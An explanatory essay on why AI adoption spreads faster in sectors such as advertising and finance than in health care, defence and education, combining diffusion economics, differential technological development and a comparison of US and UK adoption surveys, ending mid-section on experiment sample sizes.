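# Why AI spreads faster in some sectors than in others, and whether policy can put protective uses first

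## The adoption decision and the idea of differential development

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks such as recognizing images, predicting behavior, and writing text or computer code. Advertisers use it to target ads, banks to spot fraud, armed forces to sort surveillance images, hospitals to read scans, and teachers and students to prepare lessons and essays. These sectors have adopted it at different speeds, although a hospital and an advertising agency can often buy the same underlying model. The differences affect safety as well as business. Some uses of AI protect people and others endanger them, so a government may want the protective ones to spread first.

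Economists studied the spread of new tools long before AI, and their terms also apply to AI. Adoption is a person's or organization's decision to use an AI system in their work, and the use that follows. Diffusion is the spread of adoption through a sector or an economy over time.

### How a technology spreads

*Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) found that hybrid seed's share of US corn acreage followed an S-shaped curve almost everywhere, growing slowly at first, fastest near the midpoint, and slowly again as it approached a ceiling. Hybrids reached a tenth of corn acreage in parts of Iowa by 1936, but in parts of Alabama only after 1948. Griliches attributed this gap largely to differences in the profits that seed companies and farmers could expect.

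*Adoption of New Technology* (Hall and Khan, 2003) describes two processes that can produce the S-shaped adoption curve. In the first, potential users place different values on the technology, and each adopts once the price falls below that value. A few value it very highly, most are near the middle, and a few hardly want it, so adoption starts slowly, speeds up and tails off. In the second, everyone values the technology equally but people learn of it from their neighbors. Adoption speeds up as each new user informs others, then slows when few uninformed people remain. A subsidy does more to speed adoption when price is the obstacle, and a public demonstration does more when people don't know about the technology.

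The curve can also hide how much each adopter uses the technology. Almost no farmer in Griliches's data planted all of his corn with hybrid seed the first time he tried it. With AI, too, whether an adopter uses it at all is distinct from depth of use, which is the number of tasks, staff and hours the adopter gives to it.

AI, like electricity, is a general-purpose technology, meaning that it has uses across most of the economy. Such a technology tends to spread unevenly because each use requires its own adaptation and brings its own benefit. The same was true of hybrid corn on a smaller scale. Breeders had to develop superior hybrids separately for each locality, and Griliches found that seed producers went first to the areas with the densest markets. Hybrids outyielded older varieties by roughly 15 to 20 percent in most places, so farmers gained more bushels, and more money, where yields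 were already high. General-purpose technologies can differ in how unevenly they spread, though. *General purpose technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2005) compares electricity with information technology and finds that electricity spread faster and more evenly across sectors.

### A rule for the adoption decision

At any moment an organization is choosing between adopting now and putting the decision off, Hall and Khan point out. The benefits of a new technology arrive year by year for as long as the organization uses it. Most of the costs, especially the cost of learning to use it, come at the start, and the organization cannot get them back. A simple version of this calculation, with the cost of errors added, is to adopt if

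sV − qL > C/T

Here V is the tool's total yearly benefit, and s is the captured share, the part of that benefit that goes to the organization making the decision. The yearly chance of a costly error is q, and L is the adopter's loss from such an error. C is the one-time cost of approval and integration, T is the number of years of use over which the adopter can spread that cost, and D is the delay before use can begin.

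Two adopters can differ widely even when their tools are equally valuable. Suppose that a hospital and an advertiser are each considering a tool with a benefit of $1 million a year.

| Yearly amount | Hospital | Advertiser |
|---|---|---|
| Total benefit, V | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Captured share, s | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Captured benefit, sV | $300,000 | $900,000 |
| Expected cost of errors, qL | $100,000 | near zero |
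| Approval and integration, C/T | $180,000 | $10,000 |
| Left for the adopter | $20,000 | $890,000 |

The hospital's error cost could come from a 2 percent yearly chance of a $5 million loss. The advertiser's tool may well make more mistakes, but showing someone the wrong ad costs very little. Both organizations pass the test, but the hospital passes so narrowly that almost any bad news would reverse its decision.

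Four features of a sector account for most of the differences between the columns. Data affects V, because a tool works better with plentiful, relevant records, and it affects how soon anyone knows what V is. Feedback delay is the time it takes to learn reliably whether a system's output was right. An advertiser can count clicks the same day, whereas a hospital may wait months to learn whether a scan really showed a tumor. Rules affect C and D, most directly through prior approval, the requirement that a regulator clear a product before anyone sells or uses it. Liability determines qL. Procurement and payment determine s, because the organization that buys a tool may not be the one that saves money from it. They also add to D where purchases must wait for a budget or a contract.

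When tools go out of date quickly, even a short delay can turn a yearly surplus into a loss, because C is spread over fewer years of use. Suppose the hospital's C is $900,000, or the $180,000 a year shown in the table over five years, and a better tool will replace this one in five years whatever the hospital does. If approval takes a year, four years of use remain, so C/T rises to $225,000 and the $20,000 yearly surplus becomes a $25,000 yearly loss. For the advertiser, the same delay would raise C/T from $10,000 to $12,500, which would not change the decision.

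The rule is also too generous to adoption because it treats V as known. When the benefit is uncertain and the cost is unrecoverable, waiting has what economists call option value. Hall and Khan conclude that an organization should hold off until the expected benefits are somewhat above the costs. Suppose that V for the invented hospital is either $1.4 million or $600,000, with equal chances, so that the average is still $1 million. Adopting today yields a net gain of $700,000 over five years in the good case and a net loss of $500,000 in the bad one, for an average gain of $100,000. If the hospital instead waits a year to see how the tool performs elsewhere and adopts only in the good case, it gains $380,000 over four years of use in that case and nothing in the bad one. The average gain is then $190,000, so waiting is the better choice even though the tool passed the test at the outset.

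In the bad case, a hospital that adopted early would still gain $80,000 a year after error costs and could not recover the $900,000 it had spent, so it would keep using a tool it regretted buying. That fits Hall and Khan's observation that organizations rarely abandon a new technology for an old one. The advertiser profits at either value of V, so it has no reason to wait.

An organization's V and C can also depend on what others do. Hall and Khan describe a study by Garth Saloner and Andrea Shepard of US banks in the 1970s, which found that banks with more branches installed cash machines sooner. Saloner and Shepard attributed this to a network effect, in which each cash machine is worth more to customers when the bank has many others. Hall and Khan also describe Susan Helper's 1995 study of American auto parts suppliers. Among firms that stood to gain a lot of efficiency from computer-controlled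 machine tools but lacked a stable customer base, fewer than half adopted them. Even a tool that would eventually pay for itself is a poor investment for a firm that cannot count on having buyers long enough to recover C.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule counts effects on people outside the organization only where the law or the market makes the organization pay for them. Let H be the yearly harm to outsiders, including any part of the cost of errors that the adopter does not bear. For society as a whole, the tool is worth using if V − H − qL > C/T. The private test is therefore too strict when (1 − s)V, the benefit that goes to others, is larger than H, and too lenient when it is smaller.

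Private adoption is too slow when a tool benefits outsiders and too fast when it harms them. In the example, patients and insurers receive $700,000 a year from the hospital's tool, so society's surplus is $720,000 while the hospital's is only $20,000. If integration cost another $30,000 a year, the hospital would decline the tool and society would forgo $690,000 a year. Suppose the advertiser's tool works by finding people who are easy to mislead, and costs them $1.2 million a year. The advertiser still makes $890,000 a year, but society loses $210,000 on balance.

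This reasoning is standard in environmental economics. In a research note, the New Zealand research institute Motu applied it to farmers deciding whether to adopt a cleaner production technology, and concluded that their rate of adoption would probably differ from the socially best one. AI differs in that one underlying model can serve uses ranging from nearly pure protection to nearly pure harm.

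### Differential development

One policy response to that range, differential technological development, predates current AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed it in *Existential Risks* (2002), a paper on threats to human survival. He argued that with many independent states and little surveillance, nobody can fully prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but not for self-replicating machines that could destroy the natural environment after a single breach. Policy can still influence how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in which order. Bostrom therefore wanted to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biotechnology, this meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, sensors and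 diagnostics while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

The physicist Michael Nielsen considers the proposal too dismissive of bans. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), he observes that house locks are worth having even though they do not stop a determined burglar. The point is fair, but it does not weaken the case for influencing the order in which technologies arrive, since a partial ban is one way to delay a technology.

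Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the proposal into a method for governments and research funders. They set technologies that increase risk against three kinds that reduce it. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, a chapter based partly on that paper, which he co-wrote, defines the three and gives examples:

- Safety technologies modify the risky technology itself. Carbon capture on a coal plant is one.
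- Defensive technologies reduce the damage and leave the risky technology as it is. Encryption that can withstand future quantum computers would protect secrets without changing the computers.
- Substitute technologies deliver the same benefit with less risk, as solar power does in place of fossil fuels.

Differential development works only if someone can tell in advance which technologies are protective and which are risky, and can change when they arrive. Sandbrink and colleagues found that both are sometimes possible. Sandberg expects the approach to work best when a protective technology acts directly on the problem, and less well for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are mixed and hard to predict. AI is a general-purpose technology, so it falls into the second category.

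Even narrower technologies are hard to classify as protective or dangerous. Nielsen gives the example of a missile shield, which seems purely defensive but may make a country readier to strike first by protecting it from retaliation. He also notes that Bostrom's 2002 paper counted surveillance among the technologies that reduce risk, but Nielsen expects it to increase risk by default. Technologies that can serve both protective and dangerous ends are called dual-use.

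Sorting uses is easier than sorting technologies, though still not easy. A protective use of AI lowers the risk or the damage from other technologies, from attackers or from nature. Examples are finding flaws in a hospital's software so that its staff can repair them, and detecting an epidemic early. A beneficial use is one whose benefits to society exceed its harms, whether or not it protects anyone from a threat, such as a program that spares nurses an hour of paperwork. A dangerous use, such as automated fraud, does large harm to people who did not choose it, so H in the adoption rule is large. These categories can overlap. A face recognition system might catch enough criminals to be beneficial on balance and still be dangerous to the people it wrongly identifies.

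### Developing a technology and adopting it

Bostrom's original wording referred to the "implementation" of technologies, and he wanted defenses deployed, not just invented, before offensive capabilities spread. His 2019 restatement, which Nielsen sets beside the original, speaks of "development" instead. The difference matters because a protective technology has to be used to protect anyone. For example, permissive action links, coded locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, became available in the 1960s. Sandberg notes that the US military resented them and lagged for many years in putting them into practice despite a mandate, and that the codes may deliberately have been all zeros. In terms of the rule, the armed services saw a large drawback in a lock that might fail in wartime, while most of the benefit went to everyone else.

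Differential development in the broad sense therefore covers adoption as well as invention. Policymakers try to bring protective and beneficial uses into practice before dangerous ones. Sandbrink and colleagues wrote in the first version of their abstract that the approach can help even late in the diffusion of a harmful technology, long after its development has ended. *AI Tools for Existential Security*, by Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, applies the idea to particular AI applications. Broad progress in AI may be hard to steer, but people can bring forward a given application by preparing its data, building its interface or removing other barriers to its adoption.

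Such measures change specific terms of the rule. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a study of how to give cyber defenders an advantage through AI, recommends tax incentives for operators of critical infrastructure that adopt tools for finding misconfigured systems. These incentives reduce C. It also recommends regulatory sandboxes, which let firms try a product under relaxed rules and can reduce D. Policies against dangerous uses instead raise the adopter's costs or lengthen the delay. Slower spread also leaves more time for laws and countermeasures, as *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) notes.

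Adoption is the wrong measure of some dangers. A fraud tool does harm roughly in proportion to the number of people using it, so slowing its spread helps. But a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). The paper recommends tying security policy mainly to demonstrated capabilities instead of widespread deployment. It also acknowledges that practical barriers affect whether a new capability favors attackers. Still, where one user is enough to cause a catastrophe, low adoption offers little reassurance, and policy has to act on development or on access to the model.

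## How far AI has spread in the five sectors

Government agencies and central banks now publish AI adoption rates by industry. But their estimates for the US economy range from under 20 percent to nearly 80 percent, and their industry lists have no category for advertising or defense.

### Adoption rates by industry

The largest source is the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every two weeks. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) describe its design in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. The sample of about 1.2 million businesses is split into six panels that take turns, so each business receives the questions once every 12 weeks for a year. Only nonfarm businesses with employees and at least $1,000 in receipts are eligible. A business counts as an adopter if it reports using AI "in any of its business functions" in the last two weeks. In the winter of 2025–26,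 only about one business in ten responded, and those that did may not be typical.

In the survey wave that ended on May 3, 2026, 19.8 percent of firms reported using AI, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*. The rate was 39.7 percent in information, which includes software and publishing, 33.9 percent in finance and insurance, and about 14 percent in retail. It was 21.9 percent in health care and social assistance in the same wave, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a tabulation of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied.

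AI use in health care has risen since then, as it has in other sectors. In the two weeks ending October 4, 2026, 27.6 percent of health care businesses reported using AI, compared with 24.6 percent of all US employers. That is well below the rate in finance. Health care's lead over all employers has shrunk, from an average of 2.9 percentage points in the 12 weeks from November 2025 to 1.8 points in the 12 weeks to early October 2026. A single survey wave is a poor guide to one sector, since the health care rate went from 21.6 percent to 18.6 and back to 21.8 within four weeks early in 2026.

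The best figures for education come from a supplement of AI questions that the bureau added to the survey from November 2025 to February 2026. Garcia Luna (2026), in *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly*, reports that nearly four in ten businesses in information and professional services used AI, with education and finance very close behind. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, gives somewhat lower averages for the end of 2025: 37 percent in information, 33 percent in professional services and 30 percent in finance. Education's rate was probably in the thirties too.

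Fewer than one business in ten used AI in agriculture, construction, transportation, or accommodation and food services. Many of those businesses see nothing to gain from it. Garcia Luna found that firms with no plans to use AI most often said it did not apply to their operations. About 20 percent of them had safety concerns, and a similar share did not know enough about what AI can do. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* concludes from the same supplement that perceived relevance and awareness are bigger obstacles than affordability. Under the adoption rule, these firms either believe V is close to zero or do not know what it is, so they never weigh C.

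The British government's survey is much smaller, but its interviewers work by telephone. For the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), they completed 3,503 interviews between January and April 2026, followed by 50 longer ones. *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026) reports that adoption doubled in a year, from 16 to 32 percent of businesses. Real estate ranked second among the sectors, at 45 percent. In the 2025 wave, the leading sectors were information and communication, finance and real estate, and business services, largely the same office-based industries that lead in the United States. The higher British total does not show that British firms are ahead, because the two governments reach businesses differently and ask different questions.

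### Why the same economy gives 18, 41 and 78 percent

Allen compares three American surveys from the last two months of 2025. One covers businesses, one workers and one executives.

| | Business survey | Worker survey | Executive survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run by | Census Bureau | University and Federal Reserve economists | Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta |
| Responses | About 20,000 businesses per wave | 5,000 to 6,000 people | 1,032 executives |
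| What counts as use | AI in any business function in the last two weeks | Generative AI for one's job | Any of seven AI technologies |
| What the rate measures | Share of firms | Share of workers | Share of workers employed at adopting firms |
| Result | 18 percent | 41 percent | 78 percent |

Generative AI produces text, images, audio or video in response to prompts. The worker survey leaves out older kinds of AI, such as fraud scoring, but its rate is still more than twice that of the business survey.

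The choice of unit alone can produce a gap of that size. A hypothetical economy has 100 firms and 1,000 workers. One firm has 505 workers and uses AI. The other 99 have five workers each, and 17 of them use AI. So 18 percent of firms use AI, but those firms employ 590 people, or 59 percent of all workers. If seven in ten of those people use AI themselves, 413 people do, or 41 percent of all workers.

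Firm sizes in the United States are nearly as lopsided. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9 percent of all firms but account for 56.2 percent of employment, while those with fewer than 50 make up 95 percent of firms and account for 26.6 percent. The Census respondents reflect this mix of mostly small firms, whereas more than a quarter of the Atlanta executives work at firms with at least 250 employees.

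Even so, weighting by employment explains only part of the gap between 18 and 78 percent. In the imaginary economy the large firm uses AI, but in the Census supplement only 30 percent of firms with at least 250 employees reported using it. When the bureau's researchers weighted their 18 percent by employment, it rose to just 32 percent, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. The executive survey's 78 percent is weighted the same way, so a gap of 46 points remains. Allen thinks sampling and units of analysis are probably the biggest reason the three surveys differ, but the 32 percent figure suggests that other causes matter more for the two surveys of firms.

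One reason the figures differ is that the surveys ask about different technologies. The Atlanta survey counts a firm as an adopter if it uses any of seven technologies, including robotics, autonomous vehicles and image processing with machine learning. Counting only text generation with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, lowers the rate from 78 to 54 percent. That is much closer to the 41 percent of workers who use generative AI themselves. The 54 percent should still be higher, because it includes everyone at an adopting firm, whether or not they use the tool.

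Surveys also differ in who answers them. Executives may know more about their firms' technology than whoever fills in the Census form, where about a tenth of respondents said they did not know whether the business used AI. Allen adds that senior leaders may feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency. Executives usually report high rates of AI use. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69 percent of firms used AI.

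Firms also seem to be unaware of some of their workers' AI use. In the Census supplement, 23 percent of firms said that their workers used AI for work tasks, and those firms had 41 percent of employment. Some people at those firms surely do not use AI, so the share of workers who do should be well below 41 percent. Yet 41 percent of workers reported using generative AI when the economists asked them directly. Government employees, whom the business survey leaves out, may explain part of the gap.

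The worker surveys agree more closely than their headline rates suggest. In a U.S. Census Bureau household survey of March 2026, 55 percent of workers had used AI on the job for at least one of 11 listed tasks, according to the bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week*. But 30 percent of those users had not used it in the past week. That leaves just under 39 percent of workers as weekly users, close to the 35 percent that the other worker survey found in November 2025.

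### Changes in the Census question

Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked businesses whether they used AI "in producing goods or services", and about 10 percent said yes. It then began asking about use in any business function, and the rate rose to 18 percent. The rate had risen by about four points over the entire previous year, so most of the jump must be due to the new wording. Treating the two series as one would therefore overstate the growth in adoption.

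The new wording raised the rate more in some sectors than in others. Allen finds that the rate rose by 10.6 points (47 percent) in professional services and by 7.5 points (159 percent) in manufacturing. The percentage increase was probably larger in manufacturing because manufacturers use AI more in their offices than on their production lines, and the old question did not clearly cover offices.

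The bureau changed the wording again in October 2026. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, reports that because of an executive order, the form now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI. In Kent Applied's tabulation, the rate for all businesses hardly changed, from 24.6 to 24.2 percent. In health care it fell from 27.6 to 24.6 percent, then rose to 25.3 percent in the next wave, when the rate for all businesses was 25.0 percent. Health care had seen three-point drops before without any change of wording, so this one is weak evidence of either confusion or declining use.

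### What the surveys leave out

Business surveys don't cover the armed forces, and the Census Bureau classifies defense contractors under manufacturing, professional services and other headings according to what they make or do. The closest thing to an adoption figure for the military is the Pentagon's own count of the people using its AI tools.

The business survey leaves out public schools for the same reason. Its education rate covers private schools, private colleges, and training and tutoring companies, many of them small. It also excludes students, who can use AI whatever their school decides. Most American children attend public schools, so the survey provides almost no information about the classrooms that matter most to education policy.

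The survey includes advertising agencies in professional services, together with lawyers, accountants, consultants, engineers and computer services firms. Allen notes that the data do not allow a comparison within that group, so the rate for agencies could be much higher than the group's 33 percent.

Health care has the opposite problem, because some of its likely heaviest users of AI are counted in other sectors. Drug companies are part of manufacturing and life sciences research firms are part of professional services, while child care is counted as health care. Every firm also has the same weight, so a hospital company with thousands of staff counts as much as a dentist's office. According to Kent Applied, nursing and residential care facilities use AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient care, so the sector's average doesn't describe either group well.

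### How much adopters use AI

The Census supplement gives some idea of how deeply firms use AI, which adoption rates do not show. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57 percent of adopting firms used AI in three or fewer business functions. The most common functions were sales and marketing (52 percent of adopters), strategy and business development (45 percent) and information technology (41 percent). Firms were least likely to use AI in production, distribution and sourcing.

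The lead of sales and marketing is better evidence of AI's spread in advertising than the rate for professional services, because companies do much of their advertising work in-house. AI is evidently entering that work, regardless of what agencies are doing. But the sales and marketing figure doesn't separate light use from heavy use, so a firm that once asked a chatbot for a slogan can give the same answer as one that lets software set all its bids for ad space.

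Firms also tend to use AI for only a few tasks. Writing and editing was by far the most common use of generative AI, and 65 percent of firms kept to three or fewer tasks. Two-thirds of adopters used AI only to help people with their tasks, and only 2 percent had reduced employment because of it. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues spent an average of 1.5 hours a week using AI. Nine in ten said it had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years.

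Workers' own accounts are similar. In the survey that Allen cites, 12 percent of workers used generative AI every day. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) describes current adoption as "widespread but shallow". Workers use generative AI in many occupations and tasks, but in most of them fewer than half of the workers use it. According to the ONS, Britain's national statistics office, 15 percent of businesses with ten or more employees said that over half of their staff used AI in their daily work. The average number of AI technologies per business changed little between 2023 and June 2026.

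These figures may already be too low. In polling by the research group Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos, the share of American adults who use AI at least six days a week rose from 8 percent in March 2026 to 19 percent in August (Edelman, *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*). The poll is not limited to use at work, but it suggests that people who have already adopted AI can quickly come to use it much more.

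### The five sectors compared

The table gives the most useful measure for each sector. These measures do not provide a ranking of the sectors because they cover different things at different times.

| Sector | Best available measure | Source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | 52 percent of adopting firms use AI in sales and marketing, winter 2025–26 | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* | Covers all industries and gives no rate for agencies |
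| Finance | 33.9 percent of firms, spring 2026 | U.S. Census Bureau | Counts a small insurance broker and a large bank equally |
| Defense | Number of users, with no adoption rate | Pentagon | Not comparable with a share of firms |
| Health care | 21.9 percent of firms, spring 2026; 27.6 percent by early October | Kent Applied | Leaves out drug companies and counts a hospital as one firm |
| Education | Probably 30 to 40 percent of firms, winter 2025–26 | Estimate from Garcia Luna and Allen | Leaves out public schools and students |

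Finance has better data than the table suggests. The Census researchers found rates of 50 to 60 percent among very large firms in finance, information and professional services. The Bank of England and the UK financial regulator run a separate survey of AI in the industry, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), now in its fourth edition.

The firmest ranking is that finance is ahead of health care. In the spring 2026 wave the gap was 12 points, four times the size of the larger swings in the health care series. Allen finds finance ahead among workers as well as firms. Finance is also ahead in payment records, which do not depend on survey answers. The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes an index that Ramp, a business spending company, builds from its customers' payments to AI companies. Information has led that index since 2023, with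 finance close behind and health care well down the list. The three methods are equally consistent in ranking information high and accommodation and food services low.

The Census supplement and Ramp's index rank health care differently. In the supplement, about 20 percent of health care businesses used AI, compared with about 12 percent of manufacturers. In Ramp's index, manufacturing and retail are both ahead of health care. Each method has a bias that could explain its ranking. Ramp's records miss free tools and AI features inside other software, such as a clinic's records system. They also cover only Ramp's customers. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that 55.9 percent of these customers paid for AI in September 2026. That is more than double the Census rate for all businesses at about the same time, which suggests that Ramp's customers are unusual. In the Census data, moving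 drug companies from manufacturing to health care would change both sectors' rates.

The ranking of education and finance is not stable either. Under the old Census wording, 15.1 percent of education businesses and 11.6 percent of finance businesses used AI in 2025, according to figures in TechTarget, a trade publication. By the winter, under the new wording, the two were nearly level. The new wording may have raised finance's figure relative to education's, but some of the catching up was real, because finance's rate more than doubled in the year to September 2025, before the question changed. These figures leave out public schools, so they do not show whether education as a whole is ahead of finance or behind it.

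The order of the sectors is more reliable than the size of the gaps between them, which can depend on whether firms or workers report AI use. By Allen's figures, 30 percent of finance firms and 13 percent of wholesale firms used AI at the end of 2025, a ratio of more than two to one. Among workers, the rates were 63 percent in finance and 48 percent in wholesale, or about four to three.

The surveys can't be used to rank advertising or defense. The common view that advertising adopted AI early and that armed forces adopt it slowly may be right, but the evidence for it has to come from how ads are sold and how militaries buy weapons and software.

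## Data and feedback: why advertising automated first

Ad platforms can automate much of their work partly because they make an enormous number of predictions and soon learn which were right. Google has ranked search ads by expected clicks as well as by price since 2002. In mid-2026 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, was selling more than $75 billion of ads a year through its automated campaign system, according to its *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026). That is nearly a third of its ad revenue, which was $59.4 billion in the second quarter.

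### How a platform chooses an ad

When someone types a search, the platform has a fraction of a second to pick an ad. *Randomized algorithms for precise measurement of differentially-private, personalized recommendations* (2023) describes the usual steps. The platform finds the advertisers bidding on that search term, removes irrelevant ads, and holds an auction among the rest. Many advertisers bid an amount per click or per sale, so the platform multiplies each bid by the predicted chance of a click or sale to get the value of showing the ad once. The ad with the highest value wins.

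Suppose that one shoe seller bids $2 per click and the platform predicts that 1 percent of viewers will click. A second seller bids $1, with a predicted click rate of 3 percent. The first bid is worth 2 cents per view and the second is worth 3 cents, so the second seller wins with the lower bid. Pricing rules vary, but *Improved Online Learning Algorithms for CTR Prediction in Ad Auctions* (2024) describes the standard auction, in which the winner pays only for clicks. The price per click is the runner-up's value per view divided by the winner's predicted click rate, which in this example is 2 cents divided by 0.03, or about 67 cents.

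A wrong prediction costs the platform money. If the second seller's true click rate is only 1.5 percent, the platform earns an average of 1 cent per view. With the right prediction, the first seller would have won and paid $1.50 per click, or 1.5 cents per view. Because the platform both makes the predictions and collects the payments, it keeps much of the benefit of better predictions, so its s in the adoption rule is high.

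Each ad that a platform shows becomes a training example. The platform records what it knew about the viewer and the ad, what it predicted, and whether the viewer clicked. Engineers use these records to train the model to predict clicks more accurately. The viewer's response serves as the label, so nobody has to label the examples by hand.

This feedback has gaps. The platform learns nothing about ads it never shows, so it sometimes has to show a new ad in place of one that it knows will earn money. Most views also end without a click. Meta's systems process billions of interactions between users and ads each day, but few of these are clicks or conversions (actions the advertiser wants, such as a purchase or an app installation), according to Briefly's *Meta Details GEM Ads Model Using LLM-Scale Training*. A click also shows only that an ad attracted someone, so a fraudulent ad can look successful.

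### Automated campaigns at Meta and Google

Advertisers used to choose the audience, placement and budget for each campaign themselves. Meta's automated system, Advantage+, combines all three in one workflow, according to PPC Land's *Meta profit drops 8% to $15.8bn as legal charges hit ad gains*. Advantage+ sales grew from an annual rate of $60 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to more than $75 billion in the second quarter of 2026. More than 9 million small businesses use at least one of Meta's AI tools for making ads.

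Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has said that advertisers will eventually need to supply only a business objective and a budget, AdExchanger reported in *Meta’s Revenue Popped 22% YoY in Q2*. Meta came closer to that in June 2026, when it announced tools that need only context and guidance from the advertiser, according to Hale (2026) in *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools*.

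The predictions behind these campaigns come from several layers of models. Meta (2025) introduced GEM, a large central model that improves the company's other ad models. Until the 2026 version, each app and each kind of prediction had its own system. Rijo (2026), in *Meta says its GEM ads model lifted conversions 18.9% across its apps*, reports that GEM now learns from all of Meta's ad platforms together and passes what it learns to hundreds of smaller models that pick ads in real time. Meta's *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which a computationally heavy model processes users' histories in advance and a lighter one ranks the ads. Meta has also started using large language models to predict the best ad for each person directly, instead of scoring every possible ad.

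Google's counterpart, Performance Max, dates from 2021. The advertiser supplies a goal, a budget, and some text and images, and the system places ads across Google search, YouTube, Gmail and other services. In 2025 Google introduced AI Max, which matches search ads to a wider range of searches and adapts the ads' text. Google said advertisers who turned it on typically got 14 percent more conversions at a similar cost.

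### What the reported gains measure

Meta has published many such figures. The largest are in *Meta's Generative Ads Model (GEM)*, a post by the company's engineers (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Meta (2026) reports smaller gains from the Adaptive Ranking Model, which lets the company run a very large model when it chooses an ad.

| Source | What Meta credits | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rijo, on Meta's results of July 2025 | New ad recommendation model | About 5% more conversions on Instagram, 3% on Facebook |
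| Meta, March 2026 | Adaptive Ranking Model | 3% more conversions and a 5% higher click rate on Instagram, for "targeted users" |
| Meta, July 2026 | GEM and models of user behavior | 15.7% more conversions and 8.3% more clicks on Facebook |
| Meta, August 2026 | Learning from sequences of user actions, with other changes | 6% more conversions on Instagram, 3% on Facebook |
| Li and colleagues, October 2026 | GEM | 18.9% more conversions and a 12% higher click rate across Meta's apps |

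These figures cannot be added because they cover different models, apps and groups of users, and some probably overlap. Rijo points out that the October post gives no baseline or period for the 18.9 percent and does not indicate whether it comes from experiments. No independent auditor has checked it. Meta can test each change on part of its traffic and has a strong interest in getting the answer right, so it is reasonable to believe that its predictions have improved, though the size of the improvement is much less certain.

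Meta's ad revenue rose 26 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, to $63.06 billion, with 10 percent more ads shown and a 14 percent higher average price. But the company did not specify how much of the increase came from AI, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth as Free Cash Flow Swings to a Deficit* (2026). Meta also said that advertisers who followed its AI assistant's recommendations got nearly 5 percent more conversions at the same cost per conversion than similar businesses that did not, though businesses that follow such advice may simply be better run.

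Conversion counts include people who would have bought the product without seeing the ad. A system can raise its count by finding those people, without persuading anyone. To measure the sales an ad caused, an advertiser has to withhold the ad from a random group and compare that group's purchases with those of the group shown the ad.

Even large experiments often give only a vague estimate of whether advertising pays off. Randall Lewis and Justin Rao, in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), analyzed 25 large experiments by American retailers and brokerages. Purchases varied so much from person to person that the typical confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide, too wide to distinguish an excellent campaign from one that loses money. Advertising platforms automated the part they could measure, because feedback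 on clicks is fast while feedback on profit is much slower and noisier.

### Replacing one component

Another explanation for advertising's head start, besides good feedback, comes from the economist Timothy Bresnahan and concerns how much else a company must change before it profits from AI. In *What innovation paths for AI to become a GPT?* (2024), where GPT means general-purpose technology, he calls the early commercial uses of AI "narrow but extremely profitable". He observes that they succeeded where companies did not first need a digital transformation, which means reorganizing a business around software.

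Online advertising met that condition. Its production process was already digital, and the auction used a predicted click rate as an input. Engineers could replace a simple statistical formula with a better model and leave the bidding, web pages and billing unchanged. They could try the new model on a small share of traffic and switch back if it did worse. In the adoption rule, C was low for the platform because it was replacing a single component.

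A bank can add a fraud score to its payment system in much the same way, because software already approves or declines each payment. In a hospital, a warning about a patient usually goes to a nurse or doctor, who has to interrupt other work, decide whether to believe it, and order tests or drugs. The software does no good unless they change their routine. Training them and redesigning their work can cost far more than the software.

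At a 2024 conference on the economics of AI, a speaker described "stunningly impressive" applications at a couple of dozen companies, the two biggest being Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent (transcript in Technology Policy Institute, *The Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The speaker estimated that about 6 percent of American companies had an AI application that their management had heard of. In the rest, somebody was probably experimenting with a language model. Adoption has spread widely since then, but most of it is still shallow, as the Census supplement showed. Bresnahan's argument would lead us to expect this, since light use requires the least reorganization.

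His explanation fits the early systems better than the current ones. Meta replaced much more than a component when it merged its separate prediction systems into one central model. It could pay for that partly because its earlier, simpler uses of AI had been so profitable. A hospital or school that has to reorganize at the start has no such profits to draw on.

### How many cases it takes to learn

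Suppose an organization wants to know whether a new system is better than its old one. It assigns cases at random to the two systems, which statisticians call the arms of the experiment, and compares the results. A common approximation for the number of cases needed in each arm is

n ≈ 16p(1−p)/δ²

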